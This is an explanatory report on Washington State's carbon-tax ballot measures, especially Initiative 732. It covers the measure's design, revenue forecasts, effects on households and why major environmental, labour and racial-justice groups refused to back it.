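# Washington State's carbon-tax ballot measures and the split in the environmental movement

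## Carbon pricing, Washington's initiative process and the groups involved

Voters in Washington State have twice rejected a carbon price, which is any charge on emitting carbon dioxide. The government can set the charge as a tax or fee, or sell a limited number of permits to emit. Initiative 732, which lost in November 2016, would have taxed carbon and used the money to cut other taxes. Initiative 1631, which lost in November 2018, would have charged a fee on carbon and spent the money on green projects.

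Some opponents of the first measure, Initiative 732, wanted a carbon price. Leading environmental, labour and racial-justice groups opposed the initiative or declined to support it, then wrote the second measure and campaigned for it. State lawmakers passed a carbon-pricing law in 2021, and voters refused to repeal it in 2024. This history raises the question of whether the split delayed carbon pricing in Washington by several years or the tax would have lost anyway. The question also matters outside climate policy, because groups that campaign for AI safety laws also disagree about which bills to support.

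### What a carbon price does, and what it leaves open

The economic case for a carbon price begins with a cost that polluters do not pay. A driver who burns a gallon of gasoline pays for the fuel but not for the warming it contributes to, so people burn more than they would if the price included that cost. A carbon price adds the cost of the warming to the price of the fuel. The government also does not need to know who can cut emissions cheaply, because each firm or household compares the charge with its own cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions, and those who can avoid it for less will do so.

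Two hypothetical factories each emit 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Each can cut up to 500 tonnes, the first at $10 a tonne and the second at $50. If the state orders both to cut 250 tonnes, they spend $2,500 and $12,500, a total of $15,000. If the state instead taxes emissions at $25 a tonne, the first factory cuts its full 500 tonnes, because cutting costs less than the tax, and the second cuts nothing and pays the tax. Emissions still fall by 500 tonnes, but the cuts cost $5,000.

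A cap can achieve the same result. The state auctions 1,500 permits, each good for one tonne, and bidding sets the price somewhere between $10 and $50. The two methods give different results if the cost estimates are wrong, because a tax fixes the price of emissions but not the quantity, and a cap does the opposite. Suppose the first factory's cuts actually cost $40 a tonne. Under the $25 tax, neither factory cuts, and emissions stay at 2,000 tonnes. Under the cap, emissions still fall to 1,500 tonnes, but the permit price rises to at least $40.

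How much the choice between a cap and a tax matters is debatable. Sightline, a Seattle think tank that favoured carbon pricing but described itself as neutral on the initiative, called "cap or tax" a false choice in *Weighing the Critiques of CarbonWA's I-732*. Lawmakers can give a cap a minimum price and a soft price ceiling, or write a tax that adjusts automatically when emissions fall too slowly. A tax is simpler to run, since the state can often collect it through existing channels. A cap gives regulators more flexibility. For instance, they can give permits back to electric utilities to fund clean energy or relief on customers' bills. Sightline thought the price level and the range of emissions covered mattered more than the choice between a cap and a tax.

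Both methods raise money for the state. In the example, the tax raises $37,500 on the remaining 1,500 tonnes, seven and a half times what the first factory spends on cutting emissions, and an auction that cleared at $25 would raise the same. People can agree on charging polluters and still disagree about who should get the money. A revenue-neutral measure returns it through cuts to other taxes or rebates, leaving total state revenue about unchanged. A cap-and-invest system limits total emissions, auctions the permits and spends the proceeds on public programmes. Revenue use, meaning what a measure does with the money it raises, is a separate decision from the price, and Washington's climate campaigners disagreed most bitterly about it.

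Economists can separate the carbon price from the use of its revenue because the charge on the next tonne is the same wherever the money goes. Sightline reasoned that a sufficient price would cut emissions regardless of how the revenue was used, and that public subsidies for wind and solar power would largely duplicate what private investors would do once carbon cost enough. It made exceptions for public transport and for energy efficiency in buildings, where obstacles other than price hold investment back. This reasoning depends on the price being high enough. If voters will accept only a low price, spending the revenue on further emission cuts looks much less redundant. Still, Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax and Sales Tax Reduction, Initiative 732 (2016)* lists 25 economists among the backers of that tax swap, most of them at universities in Washington.

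### A state with no income tax and a lot of dams

Most states can return carbon revenue by cutting their income tax, but Washington had no income tax when the two carbon measures went to the ballot and relied on sales tax instead. The Washington Department of Revenue's *Washington State General Fund* (2024) shows that sales and use taxes brought in 30.9 percent of general fund revenue in the 2016 fiscal year and all state taxes brought in 58.3 percent, so sales and use taxes supplied about 53 percent of the tax revenue. Another fifth came from the business and occupation tax, which is levied on a company's gross income, so a company can owe it even in a year when it makes no profit.

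The state sales tax was 6.5 percent, with local taxes on top. A sales tax takes a larger share of income from poorer households because they spend more of what they earn on taxable goods. Revenue from a carbon tax could replace part of the sales tax, which many people on the left already disliked. But without an income tax, the state had no ready-made way to send money to particular households, and Initiative 732 had to combine cuts in the sales and business taxes with a rebate for low-income working families.

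Voters had made this tax system hard to change. They rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in a century, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026). They approved an income tax in 1932, but the state Supreme Court struck it down in 1933. That changed only in 2026, when Governor Bob Ferguson signed a 9.9 percent tax on annual income above $1 million, due to start in 2028, according to Axios' *Ferguson signs Washington income tax targeting millionaires* (2026). Backers of a repeal measure conceded defeat that November, according to Bramwell's *Washington ‘Millionaires Tax’ is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails* (2026). A lawsuit that relies on the 1933 ruling could still undo the tax. The tax came too late to affect the drafting of carbon measures in 2015 or 2018.

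Washington's energy supply, like its tax system, is unusual. Dams produced 68.5 percent of the state's electricity in 2015, according to federal data quoted in *Energizing Washington* (2016), a page from API, the oil industry's main trade association. That year Washington ranked 50th among the 50 states and the District of Columbia in carbon dioxide emitted per megawatt-hour, with only one of them having a lower rate, according to *Washington Electricity Profile 2015* (2017) from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency.

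Cleaning up power stations is often the cheapest way for a state to cut emissions, but it offered Washington relatively little because the state's power sector emitted only about 11.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015. The U.S. Department of Energy (2021) put the state's gasoline use at 68.4 million barrels a year, and burning that much releases roughly 25 million tonnes. A carbon price in Washington therefore falls heavily on motor fuel, where people notice it. A price of $25 a tonne works out to about 22 cents per gallon of gasoline.

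The state also has five oil refineries. Sightline reported that they employed around 2,000 full-time workers at the time of the first vote, at an average wage of more than $121,000. Fossil fuel workers held only about 0.1 percent of the state's jobs, but the companies that own the refineries had a great deal at stake and the means to fight a ballot measure.

### How an Initiative to the Legislature works

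Washington's citizens have been able to propose laws by petition since 1912. An Initiative to the People, such as Initiative 1631, goes straight to the ballot. An Initiative to the Legislature, such as Initiative 732, goes first to lawmakers, and then to voters if lawmakers do not adopt it.

The Washington Secretary of State's *2025 Initiative & Referenda Handbook* (2025) describes the early steps. Any registered voter may file a draft, starting ten months before the legislative session opens in January. The Code Reviser, who checks the drafting of laws, has seven working days to look for technical errors and conflicts with existing law. The sponsor may reject the Code Reviser's advice but must file a final text within 15 working days of the first filing. After that, the sponsor can change the text only by starting again with a new initiative.

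This deadline comes before the campaign has properly begun. The attorney general still has to write the ballot title, which states the measure's subject in at most ten words and describes it in at most 30 more. Anyone who dislikes the wording has five working days to challenge it in court. According to Ballotpedia, the statement of subject for Initiative 732 read "Initiative Measure No. 732 concerns taxes." Only the description mentioned the carbon tax, and neither part mentioned climate change.

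Only then can the sponsor print petitions, with the full text on the back. The Washington State Legislature's *Constitution of the State of Washington* requires valid signatures equal to 8 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, filed at least ten days before the legislative session. In 2025 that meant about 309,000 signatures, and the Washington Secretary of State advised collecting as many as 25 percent more, because some are always duplicates or come from people who are not registered to vote. The office may check a random sample, and it can certify a measure provisionally if the session opens before the count is complete, as it did with Initiative 732, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Our initiative process, from filing to checking*.

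Lawmakers then have until the end of the regular session, and the constitution gives them three options:

- They can adopt the initiative exactly as written. It becomes law without a public vote, unless opponents gather enough signatures to force a referendum.
- They can reject it or do nothing, and it goes to voters at the next general election.
- They can reject it and propose an alternative on the same subject. Both versions then go on the ballot. Voters say first whether they want either measure or neither, and then which of the two they prefer.

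Before 2024, lawmakers had enacted only six of the 39 certified initiatives to the Legislature, according to the Washington Research Council's *What constitutes an alternative to an initiative to the Legislature?*. The Federalist Society's *Eyman v. Wyman Ball and Gottlieb v. Wyman* explains that all nine justices of the state Supreme Court agreed that lawmakers cannot adopt an initiative and amend it in the same session. An alternative is the only way to put a revised text before voters that year, but it puts supporters at a disadvantage because they must choose between two measures while opponents can vote against both.

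To pass, a measure needs a majority of the votes cast on it, and the total cast on it must be at least a third of all votes cast in the election. The governor cannot veto it. For the next two years, lawmakers cannot repeal the new law and can amend it only with the votes of two-thirds of all members elected to each house (66 of 98 representatives and 33 of 49 senators). The text of the *Washington Constitution* in Counsel Stack, a legal database, shows the same rule still in force in 2026. After two years, lawmakers can amend or repeal the law by an ordinary majority. Voters can amend or repeal it at any general election.

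These rules favor groups that settle their differences early. Carbon Washington, the sponsor of Initiative 732, submitted its signatures in December 2015 and could not change the wording after that, more than ten months before the vote in November 2016. An ally who objected in January 2016 could still ask lawmakers to propose an alternative before their regular session ended. After the session, the measure could be changed only once it had passed, and for the first two years any change would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

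### The groups

Carbon Washington was a volunteer-based group that wrote Initiative 732 and ran its campaign. Its best-known figure was co-founder Yoram Bauman, who holds a doctorate in economics. The group modeled the initiative on the carbon tax that neighboring British Columbia introduced in 2008, and it hoped that a revenue-neutral tax would win over Republicans as well as Democrats.

Sightline described the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy as the state's largest coalition of organisations supporting climate action. Its members included the Washington Environmental Council, the Washington State Labor Council and OneAmerica, an immigrant-rights group. The Alliance wanted to spend carbon revenue on clean energy, on the communities that pollution hits hardest and on workers who might lose their jobs. It took no part in the 2016 campaign after talks with Carbon Washington on a joint measure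 failed, and it later became the coalition behind Initiative 1631.

Front and Centered is an environmental-justice coalition led by communities of color. Some of its members, including OneAmerica, also belonged to the Alliance. Front and Centered organized a set of climate-justice principles that 53 groups signed. The signatories wanted people of color, people on low incomes, indigenous communities and farm workers to take a full part in designing climate policy. They also wanted carbon revenue to go first to offsetting the policy's costs for poorer communities. Sightline's verdict was roughly that Initiative 732 did well on offsetting those costs but badly on involving these groups in its design.

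### Votes and laws, 2015 to 2024

- December 2015: Carbon Washington submits roughly 350,000 signatures for Initiative 732.
- Early 2016: Lawmakers neither adopt the initiative nor propose an alternative, and it goes to the ballot.
- November 2016: Voters reject Initiative 732 by 59.25 to 40.75 percent.
- November 2018: Voters reject Initiative 1631.
- May 2021: The governor signs the Climate Commitment Act, which creates a cap-and-invest system.
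- January 2023: The cap takes effect.
- November 2024: Voters reject Initiative 2117, which would have repealed the 2021 law.

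## How Initiative 732 would have taxed carbon and returned the money

The tax swap in Initiative 732 would have started on July 1, 2017. The state expected the carbon tax to raise about $2 billion a year from the second year on, roughly a tenth of all state tax revenue.

### What the tax covered

The tax would have applied to carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil products and natural gas sold or used in Washington. The Washington House Office of Program Research's *Summary of Initiative 732* (2016) lists the exemptions: fuel bound for export, fuel already in the tank of a vehicle, ship or aircraft entering the state, and fuel that the constitution or other law barred Washington from taxing. The tax would also have excluded methane from cattle and the carbon dioxide that some factories release through chemical reactions. Carbon Washington (2016) estimated that fossil fuels accounted for about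 85 percent of the state's greenhouse gas emissions.

The state's *Fiscal Impact Statement for Initiative 732* expected only about 1,500 taxpayers to pay the carbon tax directly. Drivers and householders would not have filed any forms. Most of the money would have come from fuel importers and power companies, which would probably have raised their prices to cover the tax.

Coal and gas plants in Washington would have paid the tax on the fuel they burned. The initiative would also have taxed imported electricity, based on how the seller had generated it, so that utilities could not avoid the tax by buying from coal plants in other states. If a utility could not name the source, the state would have assumed one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, about what a coal plant emits. The Tax Foundation, a national tax-policy think tank, calculated that the tax on power from unknown sources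 would have been nearly five times the tax on Washington's average mix of power.

The tax would have started at 5 percent of the July 2017 rate for farm diesel and aircraft fuel, school buses, public transport, state ferries and nonprofit transport providers. That is 75 cents a tonne, or less than a cent per gallon. Their share would have risen by five percentage points every two years, reaching the full rate only in 2055.

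Everyone else would have paid $15 a tonne from July 2017 and $25 from July 2018. After that, the rate would have risen each year by 3.5 percent plus inflation, up to a ceiling of $100 in 2016 dollars. The real price would have doubled about every 20 years. Sightline (2016) expected the tax to reach the ceiling in 2059, and the Tax Foundation, which allowed for inflation between 2016 and 2018, expected 2061.

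This was a high price by North American standards. California's permits cost about $13 at the time, and those in the northeastern states' carbon market had never sold for much more than $7. Sightline estimated that Washington would need a price of $100 to $150 by 2050 to meet its legal target of cutting emissions to half their 1990 level. It still judged the initiative's price "about right," although the Tax Foundation projected that the tax would be only $70 in 2050.

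### The British Columbia model

*B.C.'s Revenue-neutral Carbon Tax* (Government of B.C., 2008) set out the tax that Carbon Washington used as its model. The price was to start at C$10 a tonne in July 2008 and rise by C$5 a year to C$30 in 2012. The province expected to raise C$1.85 billion in the first three years. It planned to return about 42 percent of that through lower personal income taxes and 36 percent through lower company taxes. The rest would pay for a credit of C$100 per adult and C$30 per child in poorer households.

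*British Columbia's revenue-neutral carbon tax*, a 2015 review of the research, reported that the province's tax had cut emissions by 5 to 15 percent with a negligible effect on the overall economy.

Washington could not copy the details of British Columbia's policy because it had no income tax to cut. British Columbia's finance minister also had to publish a plan every year and adjust the tax cuts to match the revenue, but in Washington only the legislature could adjust taxes that way. The Tax Foundation doubted that the province's economic record would carry over to Washington. Manufacturing made up 13.5 percent of Washington's economy and only about 7 percent of British Columbia's, and much of the province's manufacturing depended on timber and other resources that a company cannot move.

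British Columbia soon departed from its own model. According to the political scientist Kathryn Harrison in Policy Options, the government returned the revenue from later increases through narrow tax credits, including ones for video game production and children's sports fees. A new government elected in 2017 raised the price above C$30 and earmarked the extra money for low-income credits and helping businesses move off fossil fuels. The province ended the tax for consumers on April 1, 2025 (Government of B.C., 2025), but kept a separate carbon charge for large industrial emitters.

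### Where the money would have gone

About three-quarters of the carbon revenue would have paid for a lower sales tax. The state rate would have fallen from 6.5 to 6 percent in July 2017 and to 5.5 percent a year later. These cuts would have cost the state about $1.5 billion in the fiscal year from July 2018 to June 2019.

Another $279 million that year would have gone to low-income workers. The federal Earned Income Tax Credit tops up low wages through the tax system and pays the most to families with children. Washington had passed its own version in 2008, worth 10 percent of the federal credit, but lawmakers had to approve the money in each budget and never did. Initiative 732 would have removed that requirement and raised the state payment to 15 percent of the federal credit in 2017 and 25 percent from 2018, with a minimum of $100.

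Finally, the initiative would have cut the business and occupation tax on manufacturers from 0.484 percent of gross receipts, the rate most of them paid, to 0.001 percent. A factory with $10 million in receipts would have paid $100 instead of $48,400. The cut was meant to keep manufacturers from moving to states with no carbon tax, which would have eliminated jobs in Washington without reducing emissions. It would have cost the state $427 million in the 2019 fiscal year.

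The tax cut for manufacturers was poorly suited to that aim. State regulators had identified 23 industries that used a lot of energy and faced competitors elsewhere, but every manufacturer would have received the cut. Sightline reported that a carbon price could raise cement makers' costs by more than 10 percent of revenue, while the tax cut would have returned less than 0.5 percent of revenue to them. Many other manufacturers would have faced cost increases below 1 percent of revenue.

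Boeing would probably have gained from the initiative. It cut the tax on selling aircraft as well as on building them, which its backers called a drafting error. Sightline first estimated Boeing's gain at up to $200 million a year, then lowered the estimate to between $10 million and $50 million after the company published how little business tax it paid.

### Two households

A typical car covers 11,500 miles a year at 22.2 miles per gallon, according to the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, so it burns 518 gallons. At $25 a tonne, the tax adds 22 cents a gallon if sellers pass all of it on, and the car's owner would have paid an extra $115 a year. (Carbon Washington rounded the 22 cents up to 25.)

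Two hypothetical low-income households each run one such car. The first is a working couple with two children who qualify for $5,548, the largest federal credit for a family of that size. The second is a retired couple with the same bills but no wages, and therefore no credit. The electricity and goods figures are Tax Foundation estimates for an average and a median household. The sales-tax saving is the middle of Sightline's $70 to $150 range for low-income households.

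| Yearly effect at $25 a tonne | Working family | Retired couple |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline, 518 gallons at 22 cents | −$115 | −$115 |
| Electricity | −$64 | −$64 |
| Dearer manufactured goods | −$43 | −$43 |
| Lower sales tax | +$110 | +$110 |
| State tax credit, 25 percent of $5,548 | +$1,387 | $0 |
| **Net result** | **+$1,275** | **−$112** |

Gas heating would make both results somewhat worse. The family's result is close to Sightline's figure of about $1,300, but it is a best case. The average credit would be about $600, which is the $279 million divided by the roughly 460,000 people the state expected to claim it.

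The retired couple do worse than Sightline expected most households without the credit to do. It thought most of these households would gain or lose only tens of dollars, though some might lose a few hundred. Much depended on who supplied their electricity. Sightline calculated that a single person earning $15,000, just above the cutoff for the credit, would have gained $82 a year as a customer of Seattle City Light, which relies mostly on dams. The same person would have lost $28 as a customer of Puget Sound Energy, which got about half its power from coal and gas. California dealt with this problem by varying its household rebates by utility, but Initiative 732 made no such adjustment.

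Sightline counted about 800,000 low-income households in the state. It estimated that about 460,000 would gain from the credit and about 340,000, including retirees and people who earned slightly too much, would not qualify.

Later research supports the broad pattern. Chan and Sayre (2024), in *Spatial Microsimulation of Carbon Tax Incidence*, estimated how the swap would affect each household in a synthetic population of Washington. Kupec (2024) summarized the results for Chan's university, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in *Researchers develop new method to assess equity implications of carbon taxes*. In the simulation, the rebate largely protected the households that could claim it, but low-income families who were ineligible because of their working status lost money. The sales-tax cut was too small to cover poorer households' carbon costs, and it saved richer households more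 because they buy more. The heaviest burden fell on suburban and exurban commuters, not on rural households as many people had assumed.

Washington later funded the tax credit without a carbon tax, starting with calendar year 2022. The credit reached 350,000 households by 2026, according to the Tacoma Daily Index's *Initiative to repeal WA income tax would ax revenue, keep added costs* (2026), and the new tax on high incomes is meant to extend it to 810,000.

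### Was the swap revenue-neutral?

Carbon Washington promised that the initiative would be revenue-neutral, but the state's forecasts showed a loss, and this "budget hole" became the opponents' main complaint. The quoted figures are hard to compare because the state's totals covered six fiscal years, and the tax would have been in force for only the last four. The table converts them to a yearly average for those four years.

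| Estimate | Published figure | Average per year in force |
|---|---|---|
| State, December 2015 | −$675 million | −$169 million |
| State, January 2016 | −$915 million | −$229 million |
| State, April 2016 | −$797 million | −$199 million |
| Sightline, August 2016 | −$78 million a year | −$78 million |
| Carbon Washington, 2016 | +$800 million | +$200 million |

People interpreted these numbers according to their view of taxes. Northwest Progressive Institute's *Washington will lose money with CarbonWA's I‑732, legislative staff analysis shows* (2015) used the first estimate to argue that the measure would do great harm while the state was struggling to pay for its schools. Bauman replied that the policy was "approximately revenue-neutral". The Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank, presented the state's forecast as an average tax cut of $200 million a year.

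Sightline's *Does I-732 Really Have a “Budget Hole”?* examined Carbon Washington's objections to the state forecast one at a time. The first concerned fossil-fuel power that Washington plants sell to other states. The initiative exempted "fuel" meant for export, and the Department of Revenue, which made the forecast, treated electricity as a fuel. Carbon Washington said the exemption covered only fossil fuels. Sightline agreed, since a fuel is ordinarily something people burn to make power, and added $94 million a year to the forecast.

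A second objection concerned imported power of unknown origin. The Department assumed that utilities would trace all the non-coal power to its source to avoid the coal rate. But utilities cannot trace power they buy on the spot market, so some non-coal power would still have been taxed at the coal rate. Carbon Washington estimated the extra tax at $81 million a year, and Sightline counted half that amount.

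The state counted each tax-credit payment once, though Carbon Washington also accused it of double-counting. The state assumed in its forecast that refunds for 2016 and 2017 would both go out in the first fiscal year of the swap, so four years of carbon revenue had to cover five years of refunds. Leaving out one year of refunds would have improved the yearly average by $65 million, and Sightline again accepted half of that amount.

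The complaint has some merit, because the extra payment would have happened only once and the four-year average makes it look permanent. But it doesn't explain the gaps in later years. The double payment would have fallen in the first year, for which the state forecast a gap of only $12 million because the sales tax would have dropped by just half a point by then. For the next three years, each with a single round of refunds, the state forecast gaps of $220 million, $278 million and $287 million.

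Together these three objections were worth $240 million a year, enough to turn the state's loss of $199 million into a gain of about $40 million. To reach $200 million, Carbon Washington needed a different forecast of emissions. The Department had assumed that Washington would keep a fixed share of the Pacific states' emissions. Carbon Washington expected the share to grow, partly because Washington's population was rising faster than the region's (worth $39 million a year) but mainly because California's climate policies would hold down emissions there (worth $235 million). The Department said it had already accounted for those policies in its model. Sightline found the Department's answers unsatisfactory but could not check the model, so it left the forecast as it was, and the largest item in the dispute was never settled.

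Sightline also found that the Department had made an error in the initiative's favor by ignoring the slow phase-in for farms and public transport, which would have cost about $35 million a year. With that cost included, Sightline's corrections reduce the loss to roughly $68 million a year, slightly less than the $78 million it published.

A modest revenue loss seems the most likely outcome. The Tax Foundation, which had serious doubts about the measure, also thought the state's estimate was somewhat too high and Carbon Washington's assumptions were too optimistic. Sightline's estimate of $78 million was 0.37 percent of state tax revenue, or 3.9 percent of the money being swapped.

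Sightline went further and called the budget hole a red herring, arguing that nobody could forecast the balance to within a few hundred million dollars. Each time the state's forecasters updated their revenue prediction for the coming year, they changed it by an average of $440 million. But those changes were to total revenue, and many would have happened regardless of the swap. The forecast, though uncertain, was still for a loss, which lawmakers would have needed a two-thirds vote to correct in the first two years.

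It was unclear whether the swap would raise or lose money over several decades. The Tax Foundation expected a substantial tax increase, because the carbon tax would keep rising after the other tax rates had stopped falling. But the one-point sales tax cut would also grow in value as people spent more, and the carbon tax would apply to less carbon as emissions fell. Assuming Washington met its emissions targets, Sightline estimated that the swap would lose about $150 million a year into the early 2030s, and more after that, if sales tax revenue grew by 4 percent a year, as it had over the previous 20 years. With 3 percent growth, the average over 15 years, it estimated a surplus of $100 million to $150 million a year in the 2030s and 2040s.

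A court could also have ruled that the carbon tax revenue from gasoline had to go to highways, a risk that got less attention but could have mattered more. Washington's constitution reserves excise taxes on motor fuel for highways. Initiative 732 declared that its carbon tax was not such a tax, but the Tax Foundation thought a court might disagree. At $25 a tonne, gasoline alone would have brought in roughly $600 million a year. If that money had gone to highways, the general budget would have lost about four times as much as in the official forecast, and the cuts to sales and business taxes would still have been in force.

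## Why major environmental and justice groups refused to back Initiative 732

Many of the initiative's critics on the left turned against it months before the state published its first revenue forecast in December 2015. The forecast gave them another argument, but they were already fighting with Carbon Washington over who should design the state's carbon price and how the revenue should be used. In "The left vs. a carbon tax," a Vox article reposted in Real Economics' *Carbon taxes and their discontents* (2016), the journalist David Roberts described the divisions as disputes over who pays, who benefits and who decides.

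### Two drafting efforts

Patrick Mazza, a climate writer who gathered signatures for the initiative, traced the split to 2010 in Daily Kos' *Washington first state to price carbon by popular vote*. After a federal climate bill failed that year, Climate Solutions, a clean-energy advocacy group, set out to pass cap-and-trade laws, which limit emissions and let companies trade emissions permits, in Washington and Oregon before trying Congress again. Bauman and other activists distrusted cap-and-trade and pushed for a tax.

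Climate Solutions was central to forming the Alliance in early 2015. The Alliance backed a cap-and-trade bill from Governor Jay Inslee, a Democrat, but the bill stalled in the legislature. Carbon Washington lost patience and filed Initiative 732, though its leaders said they would have withdrawn it if lawmakers had acted on Inslee's bill.

That spring the two groups said in a joint statement that they did not endorse each other's efforts but did not object to people working for both. The truce ended on June 12, when 23 members of the Alliance's steering committee signed a memo ruling out support for the initiative. They cited a poll in which only 39 percent of voters backed it after hearing the full ballot wording, and they warned that two climate measures on one ballot would both lose. Bauman replied that support in the same poll rose to 61 percent when pollsters explained the measure in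 simple language.

The Alliance's figure was more relevant because voters would see the official wording, and many would never hear the explanation. The pollsters also found that other carbon measures started with more support, in some cases over 60 percent, but lost support to opposition messages much as Initiative 732 did.

On June 24, leaders of Alliance member groups representing communities of color published an open letter opposing the initiative outright. The groups included OneAmerica, Puget Sound Sage and Got Green, a Seattle group that works on poverty and climate change. The leaders objected that Carbon Washington had written the initiative without inclusive input and would return the money through a sales tax that already treated poor people unfairly. The same groups had signed the climate-justice principles in 2014, and Mazza had predicted a collision that November.

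Carbon Washington's great advantage was its finished text. Northwest Progressive Institute (2015), an Alliance member that opposed the initiative, admitted in September that the Alliance was moving too slowly. The Alliance had brought together the leaders of organizations but had no proposal that ordinary activists could campaign for. Carbon Washington (2016) reported that by the end of the year it had more than 350,000 signatures, over 1,000 donors and 30 local chapters.

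The Alliance announced in October that it would run its own measure in 2016. Later that month Bauman delivered nearly 250,000 signatures to the state, just enough if every one was valid, according to Northwest News Network's *Carbon Tax Initiative Sponsors Consider Not Turning In Signatures* (2015). To be safe, the campaign needed to hand in about 100,000 more by the end of December. If it held them back, the initiative would probably not qualify.

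### The December offer

Mazza described the terms of a possible deal in Daily Kos' *WA state climate initiative conflict on road to resolution* (2015). Climate Solutions, the Washington Environmental Council and other groups in the talks wanted Carbon Washington to withhold its last signatures and join them behind a new initiative that would go straight to voters in November 2016. Carbon Washington would have an equal say in running the campaign. The other groups would also deposit enough money that, if they broke their word, Carbon Washington could hire signature gatherers and repeat its petition drive.

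The new measure was a carbon fee with set rates, which might start lower than the tax in Initiative 732 but rise faster. The money would go first to clean energy and energy efficiency, then to clean water, forests, tax credits for the poorest 40 percent of families, and help for refinery workers and others who might lose their jobs because of the fee. Disadvantaged communities would receive a guaranteed level of investment.

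On December 21 Bauman told supporters that he was leaning towards accepting. Initiative 732 had done worse than the alternative in a new poll that Carbon Washington had helped design, and the tax swap had failed to attract businesses and Republicans. Seattle Weekly (2015) reported that the alternative was significantly more popular, but Niskanen Center's *Washington State Likely to Get a Carbon Tax on 2016 Ballot* (2016), a commentary by a supporter of filing, described the gap as only slight.

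Hundreds of volunteers joined a conference call the next evening. Some were willing to throw away signatures they had worked hard to collect if that gave a carbon price a better chance. Others doubted that the Alliance would do anything in 2016 because it had done so little so far. On December 23, Carbon Washington's executive committee debated a more detailed draft of the alternative for almost three hours and rejected it. Bauman said the draft could not be changed enough in the few days left.

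Many of Carbon Washington's supporters blamed the established groups for making their offer so late. One complained, in a comment that Seattle Weekly reprinted, that the groups could have made it two months earlier, leaving time to examine it and build trust. Carbon Washington had spent months on legal review and financial projections, and nobody could repeat that work for a new measure in the week before Christmas.

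Alliance members had a different complaint. According to the political reporter Cornfield (2015), in *Voters will decide the fate of Initiative 732*, they had spent months asking Carbon Washington to stand down and were frustrated that it did not seem to worry about the damage a defeat would do. The two accounts are compatible, since the Alliance was repeating an old request on new terms.

Bauman told Cornfield that his group had started with a policy and asked people to support it, while the Alliance had started with the people and was struggling to agree on a policy. Carbon Washington therefore had to choose between a near-certain place on the ballot and a promise from a coalition that hadn't finished drafting its proposal. The insurance money could have paid for new signatures, but only if the partners had pulled out early enough to leave time to collect them. If Carbon Washington filed,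 however, it would be campaigning without the groups whose money and members it needed. Alan Durning, Sightline's director, who had been somewhat involved in the talks, called the decision disappointing and thought a unified campaign was now out of reach.

The Alliance soon dropped its plan for 2016. It said its polling showed that a second climate measure alongside Initiative 732 would not succeed, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Climate change regulation starts to take shape in Washington State* (2016). The Alliance had been warning against two measures on one ballot since June, so its withdrawal does not prove that the volunteers who had doubted it were right. It might have gone ahead if Carbon Washington had stood aside.

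### Who opposed it and who only withheld support

| Position on Initiative 732 | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Oppose | Washington State Labor Council, OneAmerica, Front and Centered, state Democratic Party, Governor Inslee |
| Do not support | Sierra Club, Washington Environmental Council |
| Neither support nor actively oppose | Climate Solutions |
| Support | Audubon Washington |

The Labor Council's executive board voted to oppose the initiative in January 2016, as its news site, The Stand, reported in *WSLC opposes Initiative 732 carbon tax* (2016). OneAmerica, which had signed the June letter, soon followed with a formal position. In its post-election statement, *Voters Reject I-732, ‘Revenue-Neutral’ Approach to a Carbon Tax*, Front and Centered described communities of color as having put up "consistent and effective opposition."

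The state Democratic Party's central committee adopted a resolution against the measure with almost no dissent, according to Northwest Progressive Institute (2016). The person who wrote a rival resolution replied that the committee vetting the two resolutions had read neither. Inslee's spokeswoman said he opposed the initiative because of the state budget, according to *Why are greens opposing a carbon tax?* (Storrow, 2016).

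The Sierra Club (2016) chose "Do Not Support" over the other options of Support, Neutral and Oppose. Its members were divided. Some had helped collect signatures (Aldern, 2016, *Carbon Tax Initiative Looks Like a Nail-Biter*), while others thought the measure unfair. The Washington Environmental Council also announced that it did not support the initiative.

Climate Solutions explained its position in *Why we cannot support Initiative 732, but will not actively oppose it*. The group praised the petition drive and promised that, if voters passed the initiative, it would help preserve the law's better features and correct its faults. Its director, Gregg Small, told Storrow in October that he had not decided how to vote and that he had never dealt with anything so painful in 25 years of environmental work.

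Audubon Washington, the state branch of the bird conservation group, was the main exception. Its director, Gail Gatton, told Fortune (2016) that members "came down on the side of urgency." But The Urbanist listed the Seattle Audubon Society among the groups that had not backed the initiative.

These distinctions mattered to the groups, but voters may not have noticed them. *Initiative 732 Is a False Promise for Climate Justice* (Mangaliman, 2016), a guest editorial for the No side by Got Green's director, Jill Mangaliman, listed organizations that did not support the measure, with Climate Solutions and the Sierra Club next to outright opponents. The Association of Washington Business ran the formal opposition campaign, which had raised only about $322,000 by mid-October, compared with $1.3 million for supporters.

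### No guaranteed limit on emissions

Washington law set emissions targets, but nobody enforced them. The Washington Environmental Council objected that a tax could not guarantee the state would meet the targets. Jeff Johnson, the Labor Council's president, wanted a cap on emissions as well as a price. In *NO on I-732*, Johnson (2016) argued that companies could pass the tax on to their customers or move jobs and pollution to another state.

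Critics often cited British Columbia, and Mangaliman pointed out that emissions there had risen despite the tax. The rise is weak evidence that the tax failed, because emissions can grow with the economy and still be lower than they would have been without the tax. The 2015 review of research on the province found that this was the case, and Storrow cited a University of British Columbia study which estimated that fuel use per person would have been 7 percent higher without the tax.

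Sightline would have preferred a cap or a self-adjusting tax, but it did not consider the lack of one a fatal flaw. A cap guarantees only the limit that politicians are willing to set. One reader of its analysis pointed out that permits in Europe and the northeastern states cost only about $5 or $6 because governments had issued too many. Sightline agreed that those caps were too loose, but it blamed politicians rather than capping itself.

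It is also doubtful that all the critics considered a cap essential. Cornfield described the Alliance's approach as a cap combined with a fee, but according to Mazza, the measure some Alliance members offered Carbon Washington in December was only a fee with set rates. In September 2016, the state adopted a separate rule capping large polluters' emissions, which Planetizen's *Why Don't Environmentalists Support Washington's Carbon Tax Measure?* suggested might make the objection moot.

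Some critics thought the tax was too low. Mitch Friedman, the director of Conservation Northwest, expected it to do little to change behavior. In *Support the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy’s carbon initiative*, Friedman (2015) said he did not object to revenue neutrality in itself. Mangaliman cited an analysis in which the tax raised the price of gasoline by only about 11 percent by 2040. The criticism is fair, but it gave little reason to prefer the Alliance's April 2016 proposal, which also started at $15 a tonne.

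### Risk to the state budget

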